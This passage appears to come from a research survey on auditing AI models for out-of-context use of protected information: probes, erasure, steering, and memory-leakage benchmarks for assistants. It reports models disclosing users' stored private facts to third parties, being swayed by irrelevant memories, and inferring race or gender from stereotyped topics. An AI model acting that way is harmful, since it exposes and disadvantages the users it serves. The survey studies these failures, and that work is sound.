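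*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) measures whether unfairness rises and falls with how strongly models encode a trait. This method involves training many versions of a model, so it suits a developer who can do that better than an auditor who has only one finished model.

### What erasure can miss or damage

Erasure along a direction removes only information that can be recovered from a weighted sum of activations. Suppose an activation is −1 for half of the people with diabetes, +1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone without diabetes. Its average is 0 for people with and without diabetes, so there is no difference in averages for the edit to remove. But a later layer that in effect squares the activation can still identify everyone with diabetes.

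In the X-ray study, after Kim and colleagues had removed sex and race, a probe that could combine activations in non-linear ways could still predict them, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91 respectively. The study's classifiers for the findings were weighted sums, so they could not have used the remaining information, but a more complex classifier might have. To check, they repeated the test on five characteristics with a non-linear form of erasure. Sex and race again had the least effect, about a fifth that of heart failure.

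Erasure can also remove too much. Suppose applicants with diabetes can afford less, with an average *r* of 2 compared with 3 for everyone else. The average activations are then (3, 1) for applicants with diabetes and (3, 3) for everyone else. These differ only in *b*, so the edit sets *b* to 2 for all applicants. The first model, which ignored diabetes, now gives a score of *a* + 2, which equals *r* + *d* + 2. Two applicants with *r* = 3 used to get 6 each, but now the one with diabetes gets 6 and the other gets 5. The edit removed information about income and made the score depend on diabetes, but an auditor who saw the scores change might conclude that the original model had used diabetes.

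She could avoid this mistake by finding the direction from pairs of applicants who differ only in whether they have diabetes. She should also erase a random direction in the same way, as Kim and colleagues did in their non-linear test, to see how much erasing any direction disturbs the model.

Erasure has not always done well when researchers have checked it against known answers. Toker and colleagues built synthetic texts, including medical self-reports in which the effect of each symptom on a model's diagnosis is known. They used LEACE, a method that makes average activations identical across groups, to erase one symptom at a time and rank the symptoms by effect. The ranking agreed with the true order in 46% of comparisons, about what guessing would give, while their best method reached 75%. A change in output after erasure can show that something along the erased direction mattered, but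 the size of the change may be a poor estimate of how much the fact itself mattered.

### Hiring decisions with realistic details

Internal edits have worked better for reducing a known effect. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide whether to interview job candidates. They used real résumés and changed the names to suggest that the candidate was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

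With a simple prompt, interview rates hardly differed between Black and White candidates or between women and men. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black candidates and women. In one model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

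The racial gaps were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta's culture and the models answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, and came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. That last test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. An auditor who tested these models only with the simple prompt would have missed the effect.

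Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open-weight models. They used a separate set of synthetic texts to find the directions for race and gender, adjusting for how much each activation normally varies. At every layer and for every word or word fragment, they moved the activations' projection onto each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps fell to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all cases.

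Another test removed the candidates' names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, have mostly White students. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the same edit greatly reduced this effect. The colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, but the edit used a race direction that the researchers had found from texts unrelated to these colleges. The edit's success therefore suggests that the models inferred something like race from the college and used it in the decision, even with the names deleted.

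Setting the projections to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, but moving them to the midpoint did not. The midpoint edit still lowered Gemma 3 12B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.7 points, and the other three models' scores by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Where there was no bias to remove, the edit changed the share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 points, so the smaller gaps did not come simply from the edit disrupting decisions in general.

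### A language model's picture of its user

A language model can also form an internal representation of the user. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether stereotyped topics affect this representation. They generated 14,000 conversations between simulated users and three open models. In each, the user gave an introduction and then asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds.

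The researchers trained probes for age, gender, race and socio-economic status on the introductions, in which the user either stated the trait or gave no information about it. The probes also had a "no information" category. To read a trait, the researchers added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the race of this user is", and applied the probe to the resulting activations. The probes were never trained on the stereotyped topics, so a reading of "Asian" after a chat about miso soup could not come from an association the probe had learned in training.

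When users gave no information about race but mentioned stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The comparison with neutral topics matters because the probes were not always reliable in long conversations. Both models' probes tended to classify users as children when nothing suggested their age.

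Neplenbroek and colleagues then checked whether the inferred trait affected the models' answers. When a user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. For some groups, however, the trait did affect answers to indirect questions. When a user asked for a story about themselves at a festival of their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, although the user had never mentioned being Korean. Asking a model directly what it has inferred is therefore a poor test of whether the inference affects its other answers.

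Models sometimes inferred a trait wrongly even after the user had stated it. When users gave their gender and then discussed interests stereotypical of another gender, the probe for Llama read the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. In Gemma's answers to indirect questions, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

The researchers also tried to correct what the models had inferred about the user by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations. This worked well when they steered towards the gender or other trait that the user had stated, but steering towards "no information" made answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often. A probe's "no information" category may reflect how people write when they introduce themselves without details, and adding that pattern doesn't remove what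 the model has inferred since. An auditor can't assume that a direction used to detect a state will also produce that state when added to the activations.

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models questions such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, income level, location and education. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most guesses were of a majority or high-status group, such as White, urban or highly educated. Because the researchers asked for these guesses, the results don't show that the models make them in ordinary use. GPT-5 may still make inferences that it declines to state. The models in the conversation study rarely named a group when asked, even though their activations and some of their other answers reflected one.

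### Race and ethnicity in clinical notes

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for the individual units, or neurons, that carry such information in three open language models. They used sentences from clinical notes that stated a patient's race or only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of birth. They trained a probe, then searched the last four layers for neurons that push the activations in the probe's direction. They checked each neuron with the *logit lens*, a method that shows which words a pattern of activations makes more likely.

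The neurons for stated race mostly corresponded to racial terms, while those for hints about race mostly corresponded to countries and languages. Some neurons linked to Black patients corresponded to words about slavery or to racial insults. This may alarm an auditor, but it does not show that these neurons affect any decision about a patient.

To test the neurons' effect, Hu and colleagues asked the models to infer race from the hints. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then reversed the neurons' contribution and made it five times as strong. Changing the neurons for stated race in this way corrected about 80% of these errors in Llama, all of Qwen2.5 7B's main type of error, and 75% of Mistral 7B's. Changing the neurons for hints had less effect. In Llama, the neurons for hints about Asian patients had been more active than those for stated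 Asian race, so a neuron's activity was not a good guide to its influence.

Multiplying a neuron's contribution by −5 shows that the neuron can change the answer, but not how much it normally contributes, because ordinary text might never put the model in that state. At a factor of 20, Qwen gave no usable label in 63% of cases.

The models in this experiment were also explicitly told to infer race, so using the hints was part of the task. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. To check for out-of-context use, an auditor would need to edit those neurons while the model made these decisions, edit a random set of neurons as a control, and compare the results for patients with the same symptoms.

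## Assistants that carry memories between contexts

What a language model infers about a user normally disappears when the conversation ends, but an assistant with long-term memory keeps some of it. If a user asks about her diabetes in March and wants help with a letter to her landlord in June, the model will write the letter from an input that includes her diagnosis. This is easier to audit than the lender's pharmacy data because a memory is usually a plain sentence, which the auditor can remove to see whether the letter changes.

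### How memories reach the model

Products differ in the details, but a typical assistant works roughly like this:

1. During or after a conversation, it saves facts about the user as short statements, such as "The user has diabetes".
2. When the user starts a new conversation, the assistant's software adds saved statements to the model's input, along with her request.
3. The model writes its reply from the whole input.

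Many products add every saved statement to the prompt, whatever the request is about, so only the model's training and instructions keep a saved diagnosis out of an unrelated letter. Other systems search for memories that seem relevant and add only those.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika with invented users in June and July 2026. The assistants stored a wide range of personal facts, including details of health and family, even when users had not asked them to. Most products of this kind switch memory on by default. The memories that users could see contained about 20% less on average than the assistants had stored, so the visible list does not reliably show what a model may draw on.

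### Disclosing a memory and being swayed by it

The obvious danger is that the assistant tells someone what it remembers. In an example from *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a model writing to a landlord to negotiate a lease mentioned that the user's nursing licence had been suspended, and gave the date.

A memory can also change a reply that never mentions it. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that remembers its user is a cardiologist. That is a good reason to use technical language with her. But if she prefers treatment A and the evidence about the patient favours treatment B, her profession is no reason to recommend A. A model that recommended A because of her profession would be influenced by the memory even if its reply disclosed nothing about her.

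An assistant's memory of a user's depression could affect the letters it writes to the user's landlord in a way that nobody could detect by reading the letters one at a time. Suppose an auditor has the assistant write 100 letters about a rent increase with the memory in the input, and 100 without it. None of the letters mentions depression, but 30 of the letters written with the memory accept the landlord's figure, compared with 15 of those written without it. If the memory had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 1% of the time.

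The landlord learns nothing about the depression, so checking the five parameters of a norm may not reveal a breach. Using that information is still out-of-context use if, under the norms of renting, a tenant's health must not affect the terms she gets.

Even a harmless memory can influence a model's response inappropriately. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models apply a user's stored preferences in messages to third parties where those preferences don't belong. For example, a user who likes jokes in her own chats probably doesn't want them in a letter to a court.

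### Counting disclosures

CIMemories is a test of disclosure. Mireshghallah and her co-authors built it from invented people:

1. **Profiles.** They generated a name, age and address for each of ten people, then picked three life events for each, such as a promotion or a spouse's infidelity. A language model wrote facts that might follow from each event in nine areas of life, including health, housing and finance. The profiles have about 147 facts each.
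2. **Tasks.** They wrote 49 tasks, each with a recipient, such as applying to a loan officer for a loan. After they discarded unsuitable ones, about 46 remained for each profile.
3. **Labels.** GPT-5 judged whether each fact was necessary or inappropriate for each task. It did this ten times in each of three roles, as someone very protective of privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if all the judgements agreed.

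For an average task, about 7 facts were necessary and 84 were inappropriate. The remaining 56 or so did not count either way, so the test covers only fairly clear cases. Limiting the test this way does not settle whether a language model should assign these labels at all.

The tested model received all the facts about a person and wrote five messages for each task. The *violation rate* is the share of facts that it revealed at least once in a task where they were inappropriate. *Completeness* is the average share of necessary facts that it included. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate of the eight models, at 14.8%, but included only 43.9% of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B included 57.6% and had a violation rate of 69.1%.

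These rates are cumulative, so 69% is not the share of messages that contained a violation. A fact that appears in one message in 1,000 has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 200 messages. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% when the researchers ran every task five times. A cumulative measure suits an assistant that someone uses for years, because a disclosure, such as telling a landlord about a suspended licence, can't be undone. But a short test will make an assistant look much safer than a long test would.

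Models often drew on the relevant area of life but shared facts from it that they should have left out. In letters to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14.3% of the inappropriate ones. Telling it to be more careful made it reveal fewer inappropriate facts but also omit more of the necessary ones.

A second language model checked the messages and counted a fact as disclosed only if the message stated all of it explicitly. A letter that only hinted at an illness would have passed. The violation rates therefore probably understate disclosure, and they don't measure whether a fact influenced a message without being disclosed.

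### Memories from the wrong part of life

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memories inappropriately influence replies to the user herself. Each of its 200 cases of *cross-domain leakage* combines a question from one area of life with 4 to 16 memories, some of which come from other areas and are irrelevant to the question. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence, and the tested model failed a case if any of its three replies scored 3 or more.

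The 18 models failed in 4% to 91% of cases, with a median of 53%. Memories about education intruded most on questions about health, with a failure rate of 61% pooled across all models. That figure is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The rate for education memories and questions about social life was 55%.

Another 100 cases tested whether models used memories that *were* relevant, because a model could avoid leakage by ignoring its memories altogether:

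| Model | Failed by using an irrelevant memory | Failed to use a relevant memory properly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | 91% | 12% |

GPT-4o may leak little partly because it makes little use of memory in general. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both tests, so the trade-off is avoidable.

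As a control, Pulipaka and colleagues shuffled the memory lists between cases, so that each question came with memories chosen for a different one. Failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12, which shows that most of the failures depended on the particular memories paired with each question. Without this control, the median failure rate of 53% could have been explained by a judge that flagged half of all replies regardless of content, or by models that answered oddly whenever their input contained a list of personal facts. Both problems would have remained after the shuffle.

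The control also helps estimate how common the problem is. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and people then checked that the combinations were realistic. A model that failed half of these cases would fail between 4% and 25% of the shuffled ones. Ordinary users' memories are not selected to cause failures, so the shuffled rates may be closer to everyday experience, though real memories do sometimes seem relevant to questions where they shouldn't be used.

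The shuffle does not rule out coincidence. Suppose a user asks how to cope with stress before an operation and has a memory about failing her exams. Many people would mention exams when giving advice on stress, so a judge who saw both the memory and the advice could easily assume a connection. The shuffle would remove the coincidence, and the apparent failure would disappear with it. To rule this out, an auditor has to remove the memory and check whether the advice still mentions exams.

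### Running the assistant with and without a memory

Ning and colleagues ran a paired test in which the information under test was a memory. They used questions with a correct answer, and only memories that were accurate and relevant to the task. Accuracy was 96.0% without the memories and 77.3% with them. Of the answers that were right without a memory, 19.4% became wrong with it, and all of these moved towards what the memory suggested. Random variation would not have produced such a consistent direction. The percentages would fit a set as small as 75 questions, with 14 changed answers, so there is stronger evidence that the effect exists than that it is this large.

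*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison to decide whether an assistant should save a memory. It generates three possible future requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where a change in circumstances makes it risky to rely on. A model answers each request with and without the memory. One judge picks the better reply without knowing which was written with the memory, and a second decides whether the memory caused the difference.

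The second judge matters because two replies can differ for many reasons. When the researchers removed it, the program's accuracy fell from 75% to 55%.

In a test on 1,079 memories that users had marked as worth saving or not, ConMem was 75.16% accurate. A program that saved everything would have scored 72.2%. ConMem caught only 39.33% of the memories that users did not want saved. Among the 31 memories that users objected to because an assistant had applied them in the wrong context, it caught 4 (12.90%).

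The scoring helps explain this. A memory earns 1 point if it improves the reply to the relevant request and loses half a point if it intrudes on the irrelevant one. The program averages the three scores and saves the memory if the result is above zero. If the risky request shows no effect, a memory that helps once and intrudes once scores (1 − 0.5 + 0)/3, or about 0.17, so the program saves it. But a diagnosis belongs in some contexts and not others, and the program can't make that distinction with a single decision to save or delete it.

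The comparison is still useful to an auditor, who can report the three results separately. She should repeat each request many times, as in the rent example, and choose requests from the contexts the norm covers. Because of redundant encoding, she may also have to remove related memories, such as one that mentions insulin.

### Facts pieced together from several conversations

Sometimes there is no single memory to remove. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, describe a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. In a third, a public directory shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a certain clinic. No single conversation reveals that the user is going to counselling at that clinic on that date, but the three together do.

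Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases like this. In each, the assistant later gets an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list, that does not require the sensitive fact. The researchers tested six memory systems with the same small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, and instructed it not to volunteer private facts. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three replies linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

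The model disclosed the fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9% when the model received the full conversations and zero when it received no history. The memory systems gave users some accidental protection, because some of them lost or failed to retrieve one of the pieces.

In another test, the researchers replaced the names and codes that connected the records with unrelated labels. In the 207 cases they compared, the service, place and date all remained visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system, from 15.0% to 1.9% with another, and from 25.6% to 8.7% when the model received the original conversations as separate items. So the risk depended on the connections between records as well as on their contents. A filter that checks memories one at a time for sensitive content will miss such cases, just as an auditor who checks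 features one at a time misses two purchases that reveal diabetes only in combination.

### Influence that a reader cannot see

CIMemories, PersistBench and MemJoin all rely on a judge that reads the text. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, object that a reply can depend on private information in ways that no reader would notice, such as its length, its layout or its choice of words. They measure this dependence with a guessing game:

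1. A referee takes a random selection from 15 memories of one invented user and puts it in a model's input.
2. The guesser gives the model ordinary writing tasks and sees only the replies.
3. The guesser says whether a particular memory was in the input.

Before the game, the guesser can practise on the same model. She writes her own memory lists, so she knows which memories are present, and collects the replies. From these she estimates how probable each reply is with the memory and without it. In the game, the best strategy is to choose the answer that makes the observed replies more probable:

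guess = whichever of "present" and "absent" gives the larger value of P(reply₁ | task₁, guess) × P(reply₂ | task₂, guess) × …

In practice nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so Fairoze and colleagues trained a small language model as a *decoder* to guess whether the memory was present. They scored it by its *advantage*, the rate at which it outputs "present" when the memory is there minus the rate at which it outputs "present" when the memory is absent. The advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect guessing.

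They played the game with Claude Opus 4.6, using tasks and memories from CIMemories, and compared the decoder with a language model that looked for explicit mentions of the memory:

| Method | Says "present" per 100 cases with the memory | Says "present" per 100 cases without it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-reading judge | 8 | 2 | 0.058 |
| Decoder | 64 | 32 | 0.319 |
| Decoder, made as cautious as the judge | 14 | 2 | 0.116 |

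The last row is the fairest comparison, because part of the decoder's lead in the row above comes from raising more false alarms. In the last row, the decoder still detected 1.7 times as many memories as the judge. In one letter to a performance review committee, both methods detected a memory about taking four days of leave, which the letter mentioned. Only the decoder detected a memory that the user had read certain books about adoption, which the letter never discussed.

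The result is strong evidence that the replies depend on the memory, because if the memory had no effect on them (noninterference), no decoder could do better than chance on new cases. The random selection also rules out the explanation that users with this memory ask for different things.

A separate experiment shows how a reply can depend on something it leaves out. The researchers told models to keep a number secret and then made ordinary requests, such as for a list of numbers. The models tended to avoid the secret number, and a decoder learned to detect which number was missing. More forceful instructions to protect the number made it easier to recover from Claude Opus 4.6's replies. The memories may have affected the letters differently, because nobody had told the model to keep any of them secret. But the experiment suggests that telling a model to be discreet can make it disclose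 less information without making its replies depend less on that information.

The game assumes that the guesser knows which model wrote the replies, can query it freely, and knows what kinds of memories it might hold. A stranger spying on a user would have difficulty meeting these conditions, but an auditor who sets up her own test accounts can meet them easily. A more serious limitation for her is that the experiment on memories covered only one model and one user profile. A decoder's failure would also prove little, since a better decoder might succeed.

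The decoder can have a high advantage even when the task required the memory it detects, or when the memory only made a letter slightly longer, so the advantage does not measure harm. Fairoze and colleagues argue for testing presence because it shows whether irrelevant information influenced the output, but the decoder doesn't determine which information was irrelevant. To establish out-of-context use, an auditor would have to select the memories that a norm bars from the task, test those separately, and then find out what they changed. For a letter about rent, the auditor could compare the terms that the model accepted with and without each memory.

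### Training that weakens the boundaries

Companies often *fine-tune* a language model, training it further on examples of the work they want it to do. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that this can make a model worse at keeping contexts apart, even if the examples contain no breach of privacy.

They wrote 3,000 office requests with two equally useful responses to each. In one response, the assistant asked for permission before using information from emails or files, and in the other it used whatever was relevant without asking. They then fine-tuned copies of six models on one type of response or the other and tested them on CIMemories and PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios about what an assistant should share.

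The models that had learned to go ahead without asking lost an average of 70.2% of their original accuracy on PrivacyLens and about 15% on CIMemories. Those that had learned to ask lost less than 1.5%, so fine-tuning in itself was not the cause. The models that went ahead seem to have learned a general habit of using any available information, which was fine in the office examples but wrong elsewhere.

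Ordinary training data had a similar but smaller effect. Two models lost 20% to 24% of their accuracy on PrivacyLens after training on sympathetic conversations, and 17% to 19% after training on customer support. School maths problems made almost no difference. The models trained on conversations and customer support did about as well as before on standard tests of safety and general knowledge, so a company that ran only those tests would miss the drop. An audit of the original model may therefore not hold for a fine-tuned version.

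### Keeping memories in separate groups

In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce leakage by grouping memories under headings such as health, finance and housing instead of giving them to models in one long list. Another language model sorted the memories. On PersistBench's leakage cases, eleven fixed headings reduced the failure rate by an average of 5.7 percentage points across seven models. Letting the sorter add headings, such as family, reduced it by 8.8 points and also made models slightly better at using relevant memories.

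Grouping the memories is an easy improvement, but most of the failures remained. DeepSeek V3.2 still failed 55% of the cases, down from 69%. Grouping helped least with memories that belong to several areas of life, such as an illness that affects someone's work and finances. It also hardly changed how often models deferred to beliefs the user had expressed in the past, which happened in about 95% of PersistBench's cases on that problem.

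Headings leave every memory in the model's input, where it can still affect the reply. Hannoon and colleagues also tried leaving out memories that did not resemble the request closely enough. Leakage fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, but the rate at which models failed to use relevant memories rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. Resemblance is a poor guide to what a task needs. This filter may drop a memory about diabetes when the user asks for restaurant suggestions, yet keep one about storing insulin when the user is writing to a landlord about a broken fridge.

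## Deciding whether a use is inappropriate

An auditor can show that a decision depends on protected information by removing a memory or a feature and rerunning the model. That dependence is a violation only if it breaks a norm, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether it does. Someone who thinks illness should never count in lending will call the lender's reliance on feature B out-of-context use, while someone who thinks a lender may consider anything that predicts repayment will not.

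An auditor can take the norm for judging a use from a written rule, a survey, labels from annotators or language models, or the law. If she relied on her own opinion, she would persuade only people who share it.

### Norms written in logic

In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, translated parts of her theory into formal logic. Their norms cover who the information is about, how it is shared, and what must happen before or after.

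Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, describe how later work extended the logic to two entire US privacy laws, the HIPAA Privacy Rule for health care and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for finance. They divide norms into positive ones, under which a flow may happen *if* a condition holds, and negative ones, under which it may happen *only if* a condition holds. A flow complies if it satisfies at least one of the positive norms that apply to it and all of the negative ones:

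complies = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

For example, a positive norm in HIPAA lets doctors disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm requires the patient's authorisation to use or disclose psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions, such as use by the therapist who wrote them. A therapist who sends a patient's blood test to another doctor for treatment complies with both norms, but sending psychotherapy notes for the same purpose without authorisation breaks the negative norm, even though it satisfies the positive one.

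A computer can check such formulas against an organisation's logs. The program that Datta, Blocki and colleagues describe marks each basic statement as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and leaves the rest until more information arrives or a person can judge it. Some questions always need a person. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime, but a log can't establish what the hospital suspected. It can't establish the purpose of a disclosure either.

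The logic can express norms about use as well as transmission, so an auditor could write that a lender may use information in a loan decision only if it is not health information. But the lender's log would show only that the model read a feature from a loyalty card, which would not count as a violation unless somebody had classified that feature as health information. Measurements of proxy strength and influence could provide the missing information by showing that a step in the model uses a stand-in for diabetes. The logic can then be used to work out exactly what the norm implies, but not to show that the norm is good or that people accept it.

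### Asking people

Researchers can use a survey to look for norms that nobody has written down. Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, asked 1,731 American adults about internet-connected devices in the home. They listed possible senders, recipients, types of information and transmission principles, and combined them automatically into information flows, all about the device's owner. They dropped implausible flows, such as a refrigerator sending its owner's heart rate, which left 3,840. Each person rated 82 flows from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The survey cost $2,800 and took less than six hours.

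Flows the owner had consented to averaged between 0.58 and 1.38, depending on the recipient, while flows for advertising averaged between −1.51 and −1.24. The parameters also interacted, as contextual integrity predicts. People minded flows of information about eating habits less when the information came from a refrigerator (−0.35) than from any other device (−0.73 to −0.53). An auditor could use the same method for lending by asking people about a pharmacy that sends purchase records to a lender and varying the terms.

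A more recent survey fits the theory less well. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 300 US ChatGPT users each judged 30 scenarios in which an organisation received their conversations. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected the ratings. The ratings did not differ significantly between hospitals and technology companies as recipients, or between research and advertising as purposes. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to such sharing regardless of recipient and purpose, or that the scenarios missed the distinctions people care about. Another possible reason is that every recipient was an outside organisation. In the smart-home survey, recipients such as internet providers scored badly compared with the owner's immediate family.

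Survey averages can hide disagreement. A score of 0 could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the respondents strongly approve and half strongly object. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) adds that rating scales are too coarse to separate similar cases and that short scenarios convey trade-offs poorly. Using B involves a trade-off, because it may help a lender avoid losses but lead it to deny loans to people with diabetes.

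Individuals may also reject a norm that researchers take for granted. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens in which sharing information violates a privacy norm. They wrote nine versions of each disclosure, from vague and anonymous to detailed and fully identifying, and asked 169 people which ones they felt comfortable with. People accepted 49.89% of the disclosures overall. Much of this acceptance need not conflict with the norms, since a vague remark about an unnamed person may harm nobody. But people also accepted 29.21% of the most detailed and identifying versions.

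The best model in the study, GPT-5.4, correctly predicted a person's answers 72.45% of the time after seeing that person's choices in six other scenarios. Such predictions could help an assistant adapt to its user, but they are much less useful for auditing a lender, because the auditor needs one standard for all applicants.

### How far judges agree

Many tests of language models take their verdicts from annotators or from another model, so their results depend on whether a different judge would have reached the same verdicts. A common measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

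kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who compared pairs of replies written by AI agents. Two people agreed 78.4% of the time about whether a reply leaked sensitive information. They would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.784 − 0.511)/(1 − 0.511), or 0.56. They agreed almost as often, 75.8%, about whether a reply left out something the task needed. But they marked only 16.5% of replies as leaving something out, so chance agreement was about 72% and kappa was 0.12.

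Four language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with each other about leaks slightly less than people did, with an average kappa of 0.47. This rose to 0.71 when the models also saw people's annotations of other replies to the same request. Judges who read the same annotations will tend to agree even if the annotations are wrong, so Tamber and colleagues also compared the models with labels they had written themselves for 60 replies. Kappa with these labels was 0.45 when the models saw no annotations and 0.54 when they saw annotations of the other reply in the pair. It was 0.62 for the human annotators' majority verdict.

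People may find it easier to agree on what a system did than on whether it should have done it. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of AI agents in offices, asked people whether an agent had used certain sensitive information, a judgment it describes as largely observable rather than subjective. A model judge matched individual annotators 83% to 91% of the time. In 38 of the 43 cases where it disagreed with the majority, it had missed a use that people noticed, so the study's leak rates are probably too low. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tested agents that operate computers, an automated scorer and a human annotator agreed closely about leaks in 50 runs.

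| Who was compared | Question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer and annotator in *Capable but Careless* | Did the agent leak information? | 0.89 |
| People in *CI-Work* | Did the agent use the sensitive information? | 0.66 |
| People in the study by Tamber and colleagues | Does the reply leak sensitive information? | 0.56 |
| Models in the same study, without annotations | Does the reply leak sensitive information? | 0.47 |

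The studies used different material, and *CI-Work* used a version of kappa for more than two judges, so the table is only a rough comparison.

Models match people's average privacy ratings better than individual ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) had 677 people rate how private texts were on a five-point scale. On a measure similar to kappa, agreement was 0.39 across the whole group and 0.54 for an average pair of people. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small model that scored 0.737 against the average of these ratings and 0.514 against individual ratings. Both studies measured how sensitive a text seemed, which under contextual integrity is a different question from whether an information flow is appropriate.

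A human check of a model's labels can also be too easy to pass. *ContextLens* (2026) had language models list the facts missing from legal cases, such as cases under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Two graduate students with a legal background judged whether the models' answers were plausible, and agreement (kappa) between people and models was above 0.9. But kappa among the three models was 0.21 for the GDPR cases. Reviewers can find several different answers plausible, so an auditor should have people label cases before they see a model's answer, and report the cases on which they disagree.

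### Do these tests measure contextual integrity?

Even perfect agreement would not satisfy Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, who argue that research on language models uses contextual integrity without its main tenets. They list four:

- Privacy is the appropriate flow of information, and does not mean secrecy.
- A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context.
- A full description of a flow needs all five parameters.
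- One has to assess whether the norms themselves are legitimate.

Of the nine works they examined, seven described flows with all five parameters, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow rather than, for example, keeping sensitive data secret or sharing as little as possible. None used actual norms or assessed their legitimacy. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, make a similar complaint about research on how people use computers, so the problem isn't limited to research on language models.

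Most of the nine works took their verdicts from laws or from people's preferences, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that neither is the same as a norm. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. US doctors have to report certain diseases to the authorities, which serves public health even though some patients may object. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also warn that a language model's verdict can change when someone rephrases the question or reorders the possible answers, and that none of the works fully controlled for this.

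The creators of these tests can respond by making a narrower claim, for example that a model follows HIPAA or that its disclosures match what most people in a survey accept. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu allow for this, as long as the researchers don't claim to have measured privacy as contextual integrity defines it. Test creators can also base each label on a court ruling. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a test called PrivaCI-Bench that takes its cases from real court decisions. Readers then know exactly whose standard the test applies, although a ruling doesn't settle what is ethical.

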